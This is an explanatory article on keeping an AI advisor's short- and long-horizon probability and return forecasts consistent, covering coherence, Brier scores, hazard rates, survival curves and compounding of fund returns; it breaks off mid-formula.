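# How an AI Advisor Should Keep Its Near-Term and Long-Term Predictions Consistent

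## Predictions at several horizons, and what it means for them to agree

People ask AI assistants what will happen next month, next year and in ten years. The time between making a prediction and the date it is about is the prediction's *horizon*. A forecaster's predictions about one matter, arranged by horizon, form a *term structure* (a term from finance, where it describes interest rates on loans of different lengths). Statisticians and philosophers have studied for about a century what a set of predictions must satisfy to make sense together. The question has become practical because AI assistants often make predictions one at a time, in conversations that share no memory.

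An employee has savings in a stock fund. On 1 January 2027 the employee asks an assistant how likely their employer is to announce layoffs within three months, and gets the answer 15%. Asked the same question in two new conversations, the assistant gives 10% for within one year and 30% for within three years. The employee also asks, again in separate conversations, what return to expect from the fund, and gets 1% over the next month, 7% over the next year and 40% in total over the next ten years.

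Each of these answers would seem reasonable on its own. But layoffs within three months are also layoffs within a year, so the one-year chance cannot be lower than the three-month chance. The assistant could sensibly have answered 10%, 30% and 50%, but not 15%, 10% and 30%. The fund figures can all be right only if the fund earns roughly 3% a year after the first year, which the employee would not have learned from any single conversation.

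A set of predictions is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. The term goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who applied it in 1937 to degrees of belief that no opponent can exploit with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses whatever happens (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dutch Book Arguments*). In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) trace many conflicts between a language model's answers to how developers train it. The usual training methods score each answer separately and don't score how it relates to the model's other answers.

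### What a probability means and how to score it

A 30% chance that the company will announce layoffs in 2027 is hard to read as a frequency, because 2027 happens only once. The usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out, treats a probability as a *degree of belief*. A forecaster gives 0 to a claim it rules out, 1 to a claim it is certain of, and 0.3 to a claim it thinks less likely than not but far from negligible. All the tests below apply to the numbers in a language model's answers, whether or not the model has beliefs.

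A *conditional probability* is the chance of one event given that another happens. If the chance of layoffs in 2027 is 30%, and an employee would have a 20% chance of losing their job if layoffs happened, then the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.20, or 6%. An *expected value* is the average of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. A fund with a 60% chance of gaining 15% and a 40% chance of losing 5% has an expected return of 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 5 = 7%, even though neither possible return is 7%.

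*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Judging calibration takes a long record, so one layoff forecast is not enough. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

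The same paper introduced what people now call the *Brier score*: the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the layoffs come and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if they don't. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2. The version here runs from 0 to 1.)

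The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true probability. To see why, let *p* be the probability the forecaster actually holds and *q* the one it reports. Its expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when *q* = *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, and 0.25 from reporting either 10% or 50%.

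This guarantee depends on when the forecast is scored. The fund's return for 2027 becomes known on a scheduled date, but layoffs can come on any day before the deadline. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that if forecasts are scored as soon as an event occurs, a forecaster who prefers early rewards to late ones does best by misreporting. Suppose it believes there is a 10% chance of layoffs by March and a further 20% chance by December, and values a reward in March 1.5 times as much as one in December. By their formula, its best report for the whole year is 33%, though it believes the chance is 30%. They also found strong evidence in data from a real forecasting tournament that people respond to this incentive.

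### Fixed and rolling targets

A prediction has a *fixed target* when its date stays the same as time passes, as in layoffs "by 31 December 2027" or the fund's return over the calendar year 2027. It has a *rolling target* when the date depends on when the question is asked, as in "within the next twelve months". The employee's questions all had rolling targets. On 1 January 2027, "within one year" and "by 31 December 2027" mean practically the same thing, but the first deadline moves one day later with each day that passes.

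When the target is fixed, the horizon shrinks as the target date approaches. Krüger and Plett (2022), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, measure the horizon in weeks to the end of the target year, so a forecast made on 1 July 2022 has a horizon of 26 weeks for growth in 2022 and 78 weeks for growth in 2023. Economists call forecasts with a fixed target "fixed-event". They call rolling forecasts "fixed-horizon" because the horizon stays the same while the target moves.

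Predictions made on different dates are directly comparable only if they are about the same fixed target. Suppose the assistant had given the coherent figures in January, with 10% for layoffs by the end of March and 30% by the end of the year. That leaves 20% for layoffs that start between April and December, and 70% for none in 2027. By 1 April the company has announced nothing, which rules out the first 10%. If there has been no other news, the chance of layoffs by 31 December is now 20 out of the remaining 90, or 22%. The employee can compare 22% with 30%, see that the risk for 2027 has gone down, and ask why. A change between two dates in the prediction about one fixed target is a *revision*.

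The rolling answer may well be 30% on both days. By April its window runs to the end of March 2028, so three new months have replaced the three that passed without incident. Someone who compares the two rolling answers will think nothing has changed. An unchanged 30% for the fixed date, by contrast, would mean that the rest of 2027 now looks more dangerous than it did in January.

Surveys run into the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks consumers for the chance that they will lose their job in the next twelve months. The average answer was 13.8% in both February and August 2026. The two figures share only the half-year from August to the following February, so nobody can tell from them whether people had changed their minds about that half-year. The European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters gets around this by also asking about fixed periods.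 According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), it collects forecasts for one and two years ahead and for the current and next calendar year. The calendar-year target stays the same in every survey within a year, so an analyst can follow revisions to the forecast.

### Agreement at one time, over time, and with the prose

The most basic kind of consistency is between predictions that a forecaster makes at the same time, which must follow the ordinary rules of probability. The chances of all the possibilities must add up to 100%, so an assistant that puts 75% on layoffs and 30% on no layoffs has made a mistake, because the total is 105%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turn such rules into ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One check is that an event cannot be more likely than something it implies, and the employee's 15% and 10% break this rule.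 Another is the multiplication that gave 6% above.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session, as different users would. In one particularly bad set of answers, a model gave 40% to a small loss, 38% to a small gain, and 82% to "a small loss or a small gain", which should have been 78%, the sum of the first two.

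They measure incoherence by finding the smallest adjustment that would make all 14 numbers agree and taking the largest change to any one number. On average this was 0.2 percentage points for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 20 points for the worst, Mistral Small 3.2. Incoherence also depended on the conversation. It almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, and it rose when they added a remark that the user had about 10% of their savings in the company. The employee asks in separate chats and mentions personal details in passing, which is close to the least favourable way to ask.

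Answers given at different times must also agree. The standard rule in philosophy is *conditionalization*, which sets the probability of the possibilities ruled out by new evidence to zero and scales up the others by a common factor. The fall from 30% to 22% followed this rule, because the quiet first quarter eliminated one possibility and the other two kept their ratio of 20 to 70. An assistant that announced 45% on 1 April, with no news beyond the quiet quarter, would break the rule even if its April answers were coherent with one another. One consequence of the rule, the martingale property, is that a forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of its own next revision.

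The prose around the numbers can also conflict with them. An assistant may give a 30% chance of layoffs and add that the employee's job is safe this year, which leaves the reader to guess which of the two to act on. A less obvious mismatch occurs when the wording presents two figures as equally certain and they aren't. Krüger and Plett consider a forecaster who in mid-September expects growth of 2.1% this year and 1.7% next year. From past errors in forecasts for Germany, they calculate that a range with an 80% chance of containing the result would run from about 1.75% to 2.45% for this year, and from −0.3% to 3.7% for next year. The second range is more than five times as wide, but a reader given only the two growth figures couldn't tell. "7% over the next year and 40% over ten years" also leaves out how uncertain each figure is.

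### Coherence is not accuracy

A forecaster can satisfy every rule of probability and still make terrible predictions. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. Comparing this forecaster's answers with each other won't expose the problem, because they all come from a single distribution. Less extreme cases are more troublesome in practice. One assistant might put the layoff chances at 10%, 30% and 50%, and another at 1%, 3% and 6%. Both sets are coherent, so only evidence about the company, or eventually the outcome, can favour one of them.

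Incoherent predictions can score better than coherent ones in a single case. If no layoffs happen within three years, the assistant's original predictions of 15%, 10% and 30% have a Brier score of 0.04, while the coherent predictions of 10%, 30% and 50% have a score of 0.12 (lower is better).

One reason to care about coherence is that conflicting numbers cannot all be right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote at 40%, and of winning by at least 5% at 50%. At least one of these numbers is wrong, and anyone can see this before the election, though neither would look suspicious alone. A mathematical result also shows that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. For the employee's first two answers, one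 such coherent set is 12.5% at both horizons.

| What happens | Brier score of 15% and 10% | Brier score of 12.5% and 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs by the end of March | 0.7663 | 0.7656 |
| Layoffs later in 2027 | 0.4163 | 0.3906 |
| No layoffs in 2027 | 0.0163 | 0.0156 |

The improvement is small, and the 12.5% is only a compromise. It doesn't reveal which of the two original answers was the bad one.

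For the employee, the stronger reason is probably that a plan relies on several predictions at once. How much cash to hold depends on the chance of losing their salary soon and within the year. Whether to take that cash out of the fund depends on the fund's expected returns over one year and over ten. If the advisor gives a 15% chance of job loss within three months in one conversation and a 10% chance within a year in another, the employee could justify a large reserve or a small one, depending on which conversation they remember.

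Coherence also tends to go with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues found that models with fewer inconsistencies had better Brier scores, with a correlation above 0.9 for some of their checks and little relation for others. Andrews and Sarkar tested newer models and found a rank correlation of 0.91. These results compare different models, and a more capable model may do better on both measures, so they don't prove that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. But they do make incoherence a useful early warning, because the employee can check today whether the ten-year forecast for the fund fits the one-year forecast, but won't know until 2037 whether the ten-year forecast was any good.

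## The chance that an event happens by each of several dates

The employee's questions about layoffs within three months, one year and three years ask for three points on one curve. That curve is the *cumulative probability* *F*(*t*), the chance that the company has announced layoffs by time *t*. It starts at zero and cannot exceed 100%. It also never falls as the deadline gets later, so the assistant's original 15% and 10% could not both be right.

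People often break this rule. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* analyses a survey that asked older people in India about their chances of surviving one, five and ten years. Surviving to a date means not dying by then, so the chance of survival can't rise as the date gets later. Yet 26% of respondents gave themselves a higher chance of surviving five years than one, and 22% a higher chance of surviving ten years than five.

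### What the answers imply about the time between deadlines

Answers that obey the rule can still be strange. Suppose the assistant gives 10% for layoffs within three months, 12% within one year and 40% within three years. The figures rise, so they break no law of probability. To see what is odd about them, the employee has to work out the *forward probability*, the chance that layoffs come in a later window given that none have come before it opens. For a window from *s* to *t* it is

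(*F*(*t*) − *F*(*s*)) / (1 − *F*(*s*)).

The numerator is the chance that the first announcement falls inside the window, and the denominator is the chance that no announcement comes before the window opens. For the last nine months of 2027, this gives (0.12 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 2.2%. For the two years after that, it gives (0.40 − 0.12) / 0.88, or 32%.

These windows differ in length, so a fair comparison needs the *hazard rate*, the forward probability per unit of time, here per quarter. The chance of going *n* quarters without layoffs is the product of the chances of getting through each quarter in turn. A forward probability *p* over *n* quarters therefore corresponds to a steady quarterly risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). Dividing *p* by *n* is close enough when *p* is small but too low when it is large. For example, 32% over eight quarters is 4.7% a quarter, but dividing gives 4%.

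| Answers for three months, one year, three years | Quarterly risk, January to March 2027 | Quarterly risk, rest of 2027 | Quarterly risk, 2028 and 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 50% | 10% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| 10%, 12%, 40% | 10% | 0.75% | 4.7% |

The risk declines gradually if the answers are 10%, 30% and 50%. If they are 10%, 12% and 40%, it drops by more than 90% at the end of March and then rises sixfold at the new year.

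Scheduled events could justify that pattern. For example, the board might vote on a restructuring plan in March, and if it votes no, an agreement with the union might protect jobs until the end of 2027. The risk of layoffs would then be concentrated in March, nearly disappear after a no vote, and return when the agreement expires. Justifying the pattern takes two dated facts, one to explain the drop in risk and another to explain the rise. A general sense that the company is in trouble wouldn't be enough, because trouble that makes layoffs 10% likely by March doesn't normally vanish in April.

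If the assistant can't name any such dates, it probably produced each number without thinking about the others. The one-year answer looks like the three-month answer with a little added. A program can compute these implied risks and flag the jumps, but deciding whether a jump is a mistake takes knowledge of the company.

### Converting a risk from one horizon to another

The simplest way to extend a three-month forecast to three years is to assume a constant hazard rate. If the risk of layoffs is 10% every quarter, the chance of a year without layoffs is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so the chance of layoffs within a year is 34%. Within three years it is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. In reverse, a 30% chance within a year corresponds to 8.5% a quarter.

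*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) describes two shortcuts that people take instead of compounding the risks of separate periods. They add the risks, which overstates the total, or average them, which understates it. For example, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war compounds to 63.4% over a century, while adding gives 100% and averaging gives 1%. Adding the employee's quarterly risk over three years would give 120%.

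Compounding assumes that the forecaster knows the rate, which an assistant that has never seen the company's accounts does not. Suppose that half of all companies like this one are sound, with a 2% risk of layoffs each quarter, and half are fragile, with an 18% risk. The average risk for the first quarter is again 10%. But the chance of layoffs within three years is 22% at a sound company and 91% at a fragile one, which averages to 56%, well below the 72% that compounding gives. Most fragile companies announce layoffs early, and further announcements by the same company don't raise the total. The companies that have not yet announced layoffs are increasingly the sound ones, so the average risk among them falls.

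A smooth version of this allows every possible rate. If the rate is λ per quarter, the chance of no layoffs by time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Let the forecaster's uncertainty about λ follow an exponential distribution, with density *b*e^(−*b*λ), so that low rates are more plausible than high ones and the average rate is 1/*b*. Averaging the chance of no layoffs over all the rates gives *b*/(*b* + *t*), and so

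*F*(*t*) = 1 − *b*/(*b* + *t*).

With *b* = 9 quarters, this gives a 10% chance within three months, 31% within a year and 57% within three years. The three-month chance is the same as under a known constant risk, but the gap is three percentage points at one year and fifteen at three years.

There is some evidence that people's probabilities rise less over long periods than a constant risk would imply. Tetlock and colleagues analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and from 1997 about which borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasters were told explicitly that their probabilities could not fall as the period lengthened. On average, their answers rose by 4 percentage points from 5 to 10 years and by another 8 points from 10 to 25. When the five-year answer was 10% or higher, most of the later answers were below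 what a constant risk would imply. Specialists in nuclear proliferation came closest to the constant-risk figures, and they were also more accurate than the other forecasters on that subject.

The paper favors the explanation that people stick too closely to their first number. It also considers whether the true risks changed over time, but calls this unlikely for the period studied. Uncertainty about the rate could also explain the flatness, even if the true risk never changed. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance over five years should give 67% over 25 years if sure of the rate, but 56% under the formula for an uncertain rate. So an answer below 67% isn't necessarily an error, though 25% would be hard to defend. We can't tell from the data how much of the flatness was reasonable, because there were only 47 forecasters and they had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, which turned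 65% of all the answers into zero.

### When nothing has happened

If the employee's company gets through the first quarter of 2027 without layoffs, that is evidence that it is one of the sounder companies. Each quarter without layoffs adds 1 to *b*, and the estimated risk for the next quarter is 1/(*b* + 1), so the estimate drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11, or 9.1%. After a year without layoffs it is 7.1%, and after three years it is 4.5%. If the risk were *known* to be a constant 10% per quarter, the estimate would stay at 10%, because there would be nothing left to learn about it.

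The prediction for a fixed date falls faster. On 1 January the formula gives a 31% chance of layoffs by the end of 2027, and on 1 April, after a quiet quarter, it gives 23%. Most of the fall comes from having nine months left instead of twelve, which would lower the figure to 25% even if the assistant had learned nothing about the company from the quiet quarter.

All this applies only if the event could have happened in the time that has passed. Suppose layoffs can come only from a board vote on 15 March, and the chance of a yes is 10%. Then *F*(*t*) is zero until 15 March and jumps to 10% that day. The absence of layoffs in January and February is no evidence about how the board will vote, so the assistant should still answer 10% on 14 March rather than lower its answer a little every week.

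Other events may never happen. A constant risk of 10% a quarter implies a 98.5% chance of layoffs within ten years, which is reasonable for a large employer but not for layoffs caused by a particular merger. For the merger, the assistant needs to estimate the chance that the layoffs ever happen and, separately, when they would happen if they do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the merger eventually leads to layoffs and, if it does, a 25% chance each quarter that they happen then, given that they haven't already. The risk in the first quarter is 0.4 × 0.25, again 10%, but the total chance of layoffs by any date can never exceed 40%. After one quarter without layoffs, the chance that they will ever happen falls to 33%, and after a year without them, to 17%.

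| What the assistant assumes | By end of March 2027 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2029 | Risk for April to June after a quiet first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, known | 10% | 34% | 72% | 10% |
| Constant risk, unknown | 10% | 31% | 57% | 9.1% |
| Merger that may never lead to layoffs | 10% | 27% | 39% | 8.3% |
| A single vote in March | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

An employee who asks only about the next three months will get the same answer in all four cases. For a plan that runs to 2029, the assumption matters more than the 10%, so the assistant should say which assumption it is making.

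If the deadline passes without layoffs, the employee will probably ask about the year ahead. On 1 January 2028, after a year without layoffs, the unknown-rate formula gives 24% for the next year, down from 31% a year earlier, because the quiet year is evidence of a lower rate. An assistant that repeats 31% every January, with no bad news to support it, ignores that evidence. It would also be a mistake to raise the figure because layoffs seem "overdue", unless the risk grows over time. For example, a company that is using up its cash reserves gets closer to needing layoffs with each quarter it goes without them.

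Silence can also mean that a decision is late. Say the company has promised to announce by 31 March whether it will cut jobs. The assistant thinks it 80% likely that the company will meet that deadline, and 12.5% likely that it will decide to cut jobs, whenever the decision comes. The chance that it announces layoffs by the deadline is therefore 10%. If the company announces on 31 March that it will make no cuts, the risk from this decision is gone. But if it announces nothing, the decision is only late, and the chance that it will be to cut jobs is still 12.5%. The assistant has to find out which happened before it updates its forecast.

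### Whether forecasters take the deadline into account

In the best-known test of this, the Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting tournaments, asked forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria was to fall. In early 2012, his army was suffering mass defections and fighting had reached the capital, but the regime still had well-armed supporters and powerful allies. One randomly chosen group estimated the chance that the regime would fall within three months, and another group estimated the chance that it would fall within six (Tetlock and Gardner, *Superforecasting*, 2015).

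Ordinary forecasters gave a regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance within six. "Superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants each year, gave 15% and 24%. The forward probability for the second three months is (0.41 − 0.40) / 0.60, or 1.7%, for the ordinary forecasters, and (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.85, or 10.6%, for the superforecasters. To defend the ordinary forecasters' estimates, one would have to argue that a regime with a 40% chance of falling in the first three months would be almost perfectly safe for the next three if it survived. A constant risk would have raised the 40% at three months to 64% at six, and an uncertain risk would have raised it to 57%. For the superforecasters, the same calculations give 28% and 26%, not far from their 24%.

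Tetlock and Gardner think that ordinary forecasters ignored the length of the window. They answered an easier question, whether the arguments for or against the regime's fall were stronger, and turned the result into a number. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, compares this to experiments in which people pay too little attention to quantity when they value ducks and lakes. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, call the ability to adjust for such differences "scope sensitivity" and list it among the skills that superforecasters acquired. The Syria question is an extreme case, because on other questions in this research ordinary forecasters did respond to the length of the window, though not enough.

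People were randomly assigned to one of the two windows, so a clear difference between the groups' averages would be an effect of the window. The averages were nearly the same, which suggests that most people neglected the window's length. But nobody gave both answers, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual was incoherent. Someone who said 40% for three months might have said 55% for six if asked about both together. The experiment also can't show which group estimated Assad's chances better. The regime outlasted both deadlines and fell in December 2024, which favours the lower numbers, though this is only one case.

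This experiment works better on an AI assistant than on people because a researcher can ask the same model the three-month and six-month questions in separate conversations, as the employee does, and repeat each many times to average out random variation. If the average answers still barely differ, the model is failing to adjust enough for the longer period, and differences between groups of people can't explain the result.

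Current models have difficulty with questions of this kind. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the opening months of real news stories, with the names changed and the dates shifted so that the models couldn't recall what happened next. Almost half of the probability questions were about whether the same event would happen within progressively longer windows, from 7 to 90 days. Leaving these questions out raised the average score by 7.2 points, from 67 to about 74, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. No other type of question lowered the scores as much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models overestimate the chance that a story in the news will continue in the near term.

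In the employee's case, the advisor would then overestimate the chance of layoffs next month when the company is in the headlines. This error would differ from the one in the Syria experiment because the short-term number would be too high in itself, not only in relation to the longer-term one. The scores measure accuracy on each question, so they don't show how often a model's answers for the growing windows contradicted each other.

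### How long a patient will live

"How long do I have?" is another question about a dated event. Doctors usually work with the survival probability, 1 − *F*(*t*). Dividing its value at a later date by its value at an earlier one gives the forward probability. If 70% of patients with some disease survive one year and 31% survive five, a patient who has survived the first year has a 0.31/0.70, or 44%, chance of surviving all five, and will be too pessimistic if they remember only the original 31%.

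Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators*, tested models on the records of patients with five types of cancer. They turned each record into a short description and asked for the chance that the patient would be alive at each of 21 dates, six months apart, from the present to ten years ahead. The models gave all 21 numbers in a single answer, which makes it easy to avoid giving a higher chance of survival for a later date than for an earlier one. Repeating the test three times changed the predicted survival time of a typical patient by only about three months.

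The main results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Its average survival curves were close to the real ones for the first three years in one group of patients and the first five in the other. After that, it increasingly underestimated survival for nearly every type of cancer. A statistical model trained on data from such patients also made larger errors at longer horizons, but its errors were less consistently in one direction.

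One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is treating an uncertain rate as a known one. Suppose half the patients have a 10% risk of dying each year and the other half have a 50% risk. Overall, 70% survive the first year. Someone who assumes that 30% of those still alive die each year will predict that 17% survive five years, but the true figure is 31%, because by then nearly all the survivors are from the low-risk half. Predictions that carry the early death rate forward will therefore be about right at first and too pessimistic later, which is the pattern the study found.

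The language model was also worse than the statistical one at identifying which patients were at higher risk. For prostate cancer in one of the hospital groups, it put 75% of comparable pairs of patients in the right order, compared with 82% for the statistical model (guessing would get 50%). But its estimates of survival time for the same patients were slightly better, with an average error of 5.5 years compared with 6.6. Those errors are partly estimates, because many patients were still alive when the records ended.

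Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also tested whether the predicted curves were calibrated. In their results table, the language model's curves failed for all five cancers in both patient groups, although their discussion counts two of the ten cases as passes. They advise patients to treat the numbers as rough estimates and not as personal predictions. This advice applies most to the later years of the curve, where a patient who relies on the model's figure may plan for less time than they are likely to have.

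## Amounts and averages over short and long periods

The employee's questions about the fund are about how much, not whether or when. Predicted amounts have to be arithmetically consistent with one another. For instance, growth rates compound, so if the assistant predicts that the employer's sales will grow by 4% in each of the next five years, it implies that sales will end up 22% above today's level (1.04⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.22). If it says in another conversation that they will be 30% higher in five years, it contradicts itself, because that would take growth of 5.4% a year. Adding the five rates gives 20%, which is close enough here, but over thirty years adding gives 120% and compounding gives 224%.

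The amounts predicted for separate periods must add up to the amount predicted for the whole. An assistant that predicts profits of $10 million, $12 million, $9 million and $14 million for the four quarters of 2027 can't also predict $60 million for the year, because the quarters add up to $45 million. If the company then reports $6 million for the first quarter and the other three predictions don't change, the prediction for the year must drop to $41 million.

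Contradictions between averages are harder to spot. Suppose the assistant expects the fund to lose 20% next year and to return an average of 7% a year over ten years. Ten years at 7% multiply the savings by 1.97. If the first year multiplies them by 0.80, the other nine must multiply them by 2.46, which requires a return of 10.5% a year. If the assistant says elsewhere that it expects 7% a year after the crash, its answers conflict, because the ten-year average would then be 3.9%. The same division shows that the employee's original answers, 7% for one year and 40% for ten, imply a return of 3% a year over the last nine years.

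### Expected values add up, but medians and ranges usually don't

Every possible future obeys these rules. A prediction summarises many possible futures, and only some summaries obey the rules too. Expected values add up. In each future the year's profit is the sum of the four quarters, so the weighted average over all futures is also the sum, however the quarters affect one another. (Expected growth factors are less convenient. They multiply only if growth in one year is unrelated to growth in the next.)

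The *median* is the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the medians for short periods generally don't add up to the median for the whole period. Say the company has one $10 million contract up for renewal each quarter, with a 40% chance of losing it. The median loss each quarter is zero. If the four renewals are independent, the company has only a 48% chance of losing at most one contract, so the median loss for the year is $20 million. If all four contracts are with one customer who will renew all or none, the median loss for the year is zero. The expected loss for the year is $16 million in both cases.

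Adding up the ends of quarterly ranges can give too wide a range for the year. Suppose the assistant expects a profit of $10 million in each quarter, with an 80% range of $6 million to $14 million. Adding up the ends gives $24 million to $56 million for the year. If the quarters are independent and the errors follow a bell curve, the 80% range is only $32 million to $48 million, because good and bad quarters partly cancel out. The wider range would be right if all four quarters missed the forecast by the same amount. If orders delayed in one quarter usually arrive in the next, even $32 million to $48 million is too wide.

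### One set of paths behind all the answers

A forecaster can estimate a range for a total by simulating many possible futures and computing the total in each. OTexts' *Prediction intervals for aggregates*, part of an online textbook, does this for six months of Australian gas production, using 10,000 simulated paths. The average total is 281.7, almost the same as the sum of the six monthly forecasts, 281.8. Discarding the lowest and highest tenths of the totals leaves an 80% range of 263 to 301.

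Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that a forecaster needs to assume something about how the periods are linked. Even a complete probability distribution for each date doesn't determine the probability of events that depend on several dates, because infinitely many joint distributions fit the same separate ones. Anyone with a set of paths, however, can read off the median, the range or the chance of any event at any date, and the answers will agree because they all come from the same paths.

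Many forecasting models don't produce paths. Perez-Diaz and colleagues surveyed time-series foundation models, which forecast many kinds of numerical data without retraining for each, and found that two-thirds gave only a single number or a separate distribution for each date. One reason is speed. The Chronos model generated paths, but its successors switched to percentiles for each date, which made them much faster and more accurate on individual dates. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to add the relationships between values on different dates afterwards, by estimating them from the series' past. *PathFM* (2026) introduces a model that generates complete paths from the start.

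The paths should cover everything the employee's plan depends on. Suppose the chance of layoffs in 2027 is 30% and the chance that the fund loses money that year is 38%. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 11%. If the same recession would cause both, it could be as high as 30%. The employee needs to know the chance of both to decide how much cash to hold, and can't calculate it from the two separate answers alone.

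An assistant that can run code can simulate the paths. In conversations that share no memory, it has to start from the same assumptions each time. For the fund, these can be just an average return and a measure of how much returns vary.

### How ranges should change with the horizon

The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root, the *standard deviation*, is the usual measure of spread. For a bell curve, about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

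For some quantities, each year's change is independent of the last. The variances of the changes then add up, so if one year's change has standard deviation σ, the change over *k* years has standard deviation σ√*k*. Nau's *Notes on the random walk model* calls this the square-root-of-*k* rule. The average yearly change is the total divided by *k*, so its standard deviation is σ/√*k*. If σ is 16 points, the standard deviation of the total change is 32 points after four years and 51 after ten, while that of the yearly average is 8 points after four years and 5 after ten. If an assistant tells the employee that returns become more predictable over the long run, that is true of the yearly average, but the amount of money in the fund becomes harder to predict.

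Other quantities return to a normal level. Suppose an unemployment rate closes half of its gap from normal each year and also receives a new shock with a standard deviation of 1 point. The forecast's standard deviation is 1 point after one year and 1.12 after two, and it levels off at about 1.15 because old shocks fade as new ones arrive. If shocks never faded, it would reach 3.2 points after ten years. Weather is an extreme case. Hitchcock's lecture slides, *STAT 520*, forecast an average June temperature of 68.3 degrees for Dubuque, Iowa, with a standard deviation of 3.7. In that model, the standard deviation is the same for next June as for a June ten years away.

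A long-range forecast's range can be far too wide or too narrow if the model misdescribes how the series moves. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024) tested six simple models on 136 economic series, most of them about 150 years long. Using only earlier data, each model gave a 68% range for the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. For growth, inflation, stock returns and other series that tend to return to normal, the ten-year ranges from a model that assumes such a return typically contained the result 70% of the time. Those from a model that lets the series wander freely contained it 95% of the time, so they were much too wide. For interest rates and other series that do wander, the free-wandering model's ranges contained the result 70% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that treated every year as an independent draw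 around a fixed average.

None of the six models was well calibrated at fifty years. The evidence is also weakest at that horizon, because each series contained at most two separate fifty-year periods to test. An assistant that gives a range for the average interest rate over the next fifty years should say that no standard method has a good record of predicting that far ahead.

### The chance that the fund loses money

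For the fund it helps to use *log returns*. The log return is the natural logarithm of one plus the return, so a gain of 10% is a log return of 9.5%. Compounding ordinary returns amounts to adding log returns. Assume that the fund's yearly log returns are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 16%. Over *k* years the total has a mean of 5*k* and a standard deviation of 16√*k*. The fund loses money if the total is below zero, which has probability

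Φ(−5*k* / (16√*k*)) = Φ(−0.3125√*k*),

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*. For one month, *k* is 1/12.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a loss | 46% | 38% | 16% |
| Median return | 0.4% | 5% | 65% |
| Expected return | 0.5% | 6.5% | 87% |
| 80% range for the total return | −5% to 7% | −14% to 29% | −14% to 215% |

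The chance of a loss falls as the horizon lengthens because the mean grows in proportion to time, while the spread grows only with the square root of time. The expected return is higher than the median because a few very good outcomes raise the average. If the assistant gives the expected return of 6.5% for one year and the median return of 65% for ten, the answers will seem to conflict, since 6.5% a year compounds to about 88% over ten years. Both answers are correct, but the assistant has to say which one is an expected return and which is a median.

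The ten-year column describes only where the fund ends up. The chance that it is at least 20% below its starting value after ten years is 8%, but the chance that it is that far down at some point during the ten years is 37%. The second figure depends on how the fund's values at different dates are related. Suppose chance set the fund's percentile at the start and it never changed, so that a fund in the worst tenth after one year stayed there for all ten. The table would be the same, but the chance of ever being at least 20% down would be 9%. An employee who would panic and sell after a 20% fall needs to know whether the chance of one is 37% or 9%.

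### When the average itself is uncertain

So far the assistant has known the fund's true mean. Now let the mean be uncertain by 2 points, so that it follows a bell curve around 5% with a standard deviation of 2. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, give the variance of the *k*-year log return in this case as

*k*σ² + *k*²Var(μ),

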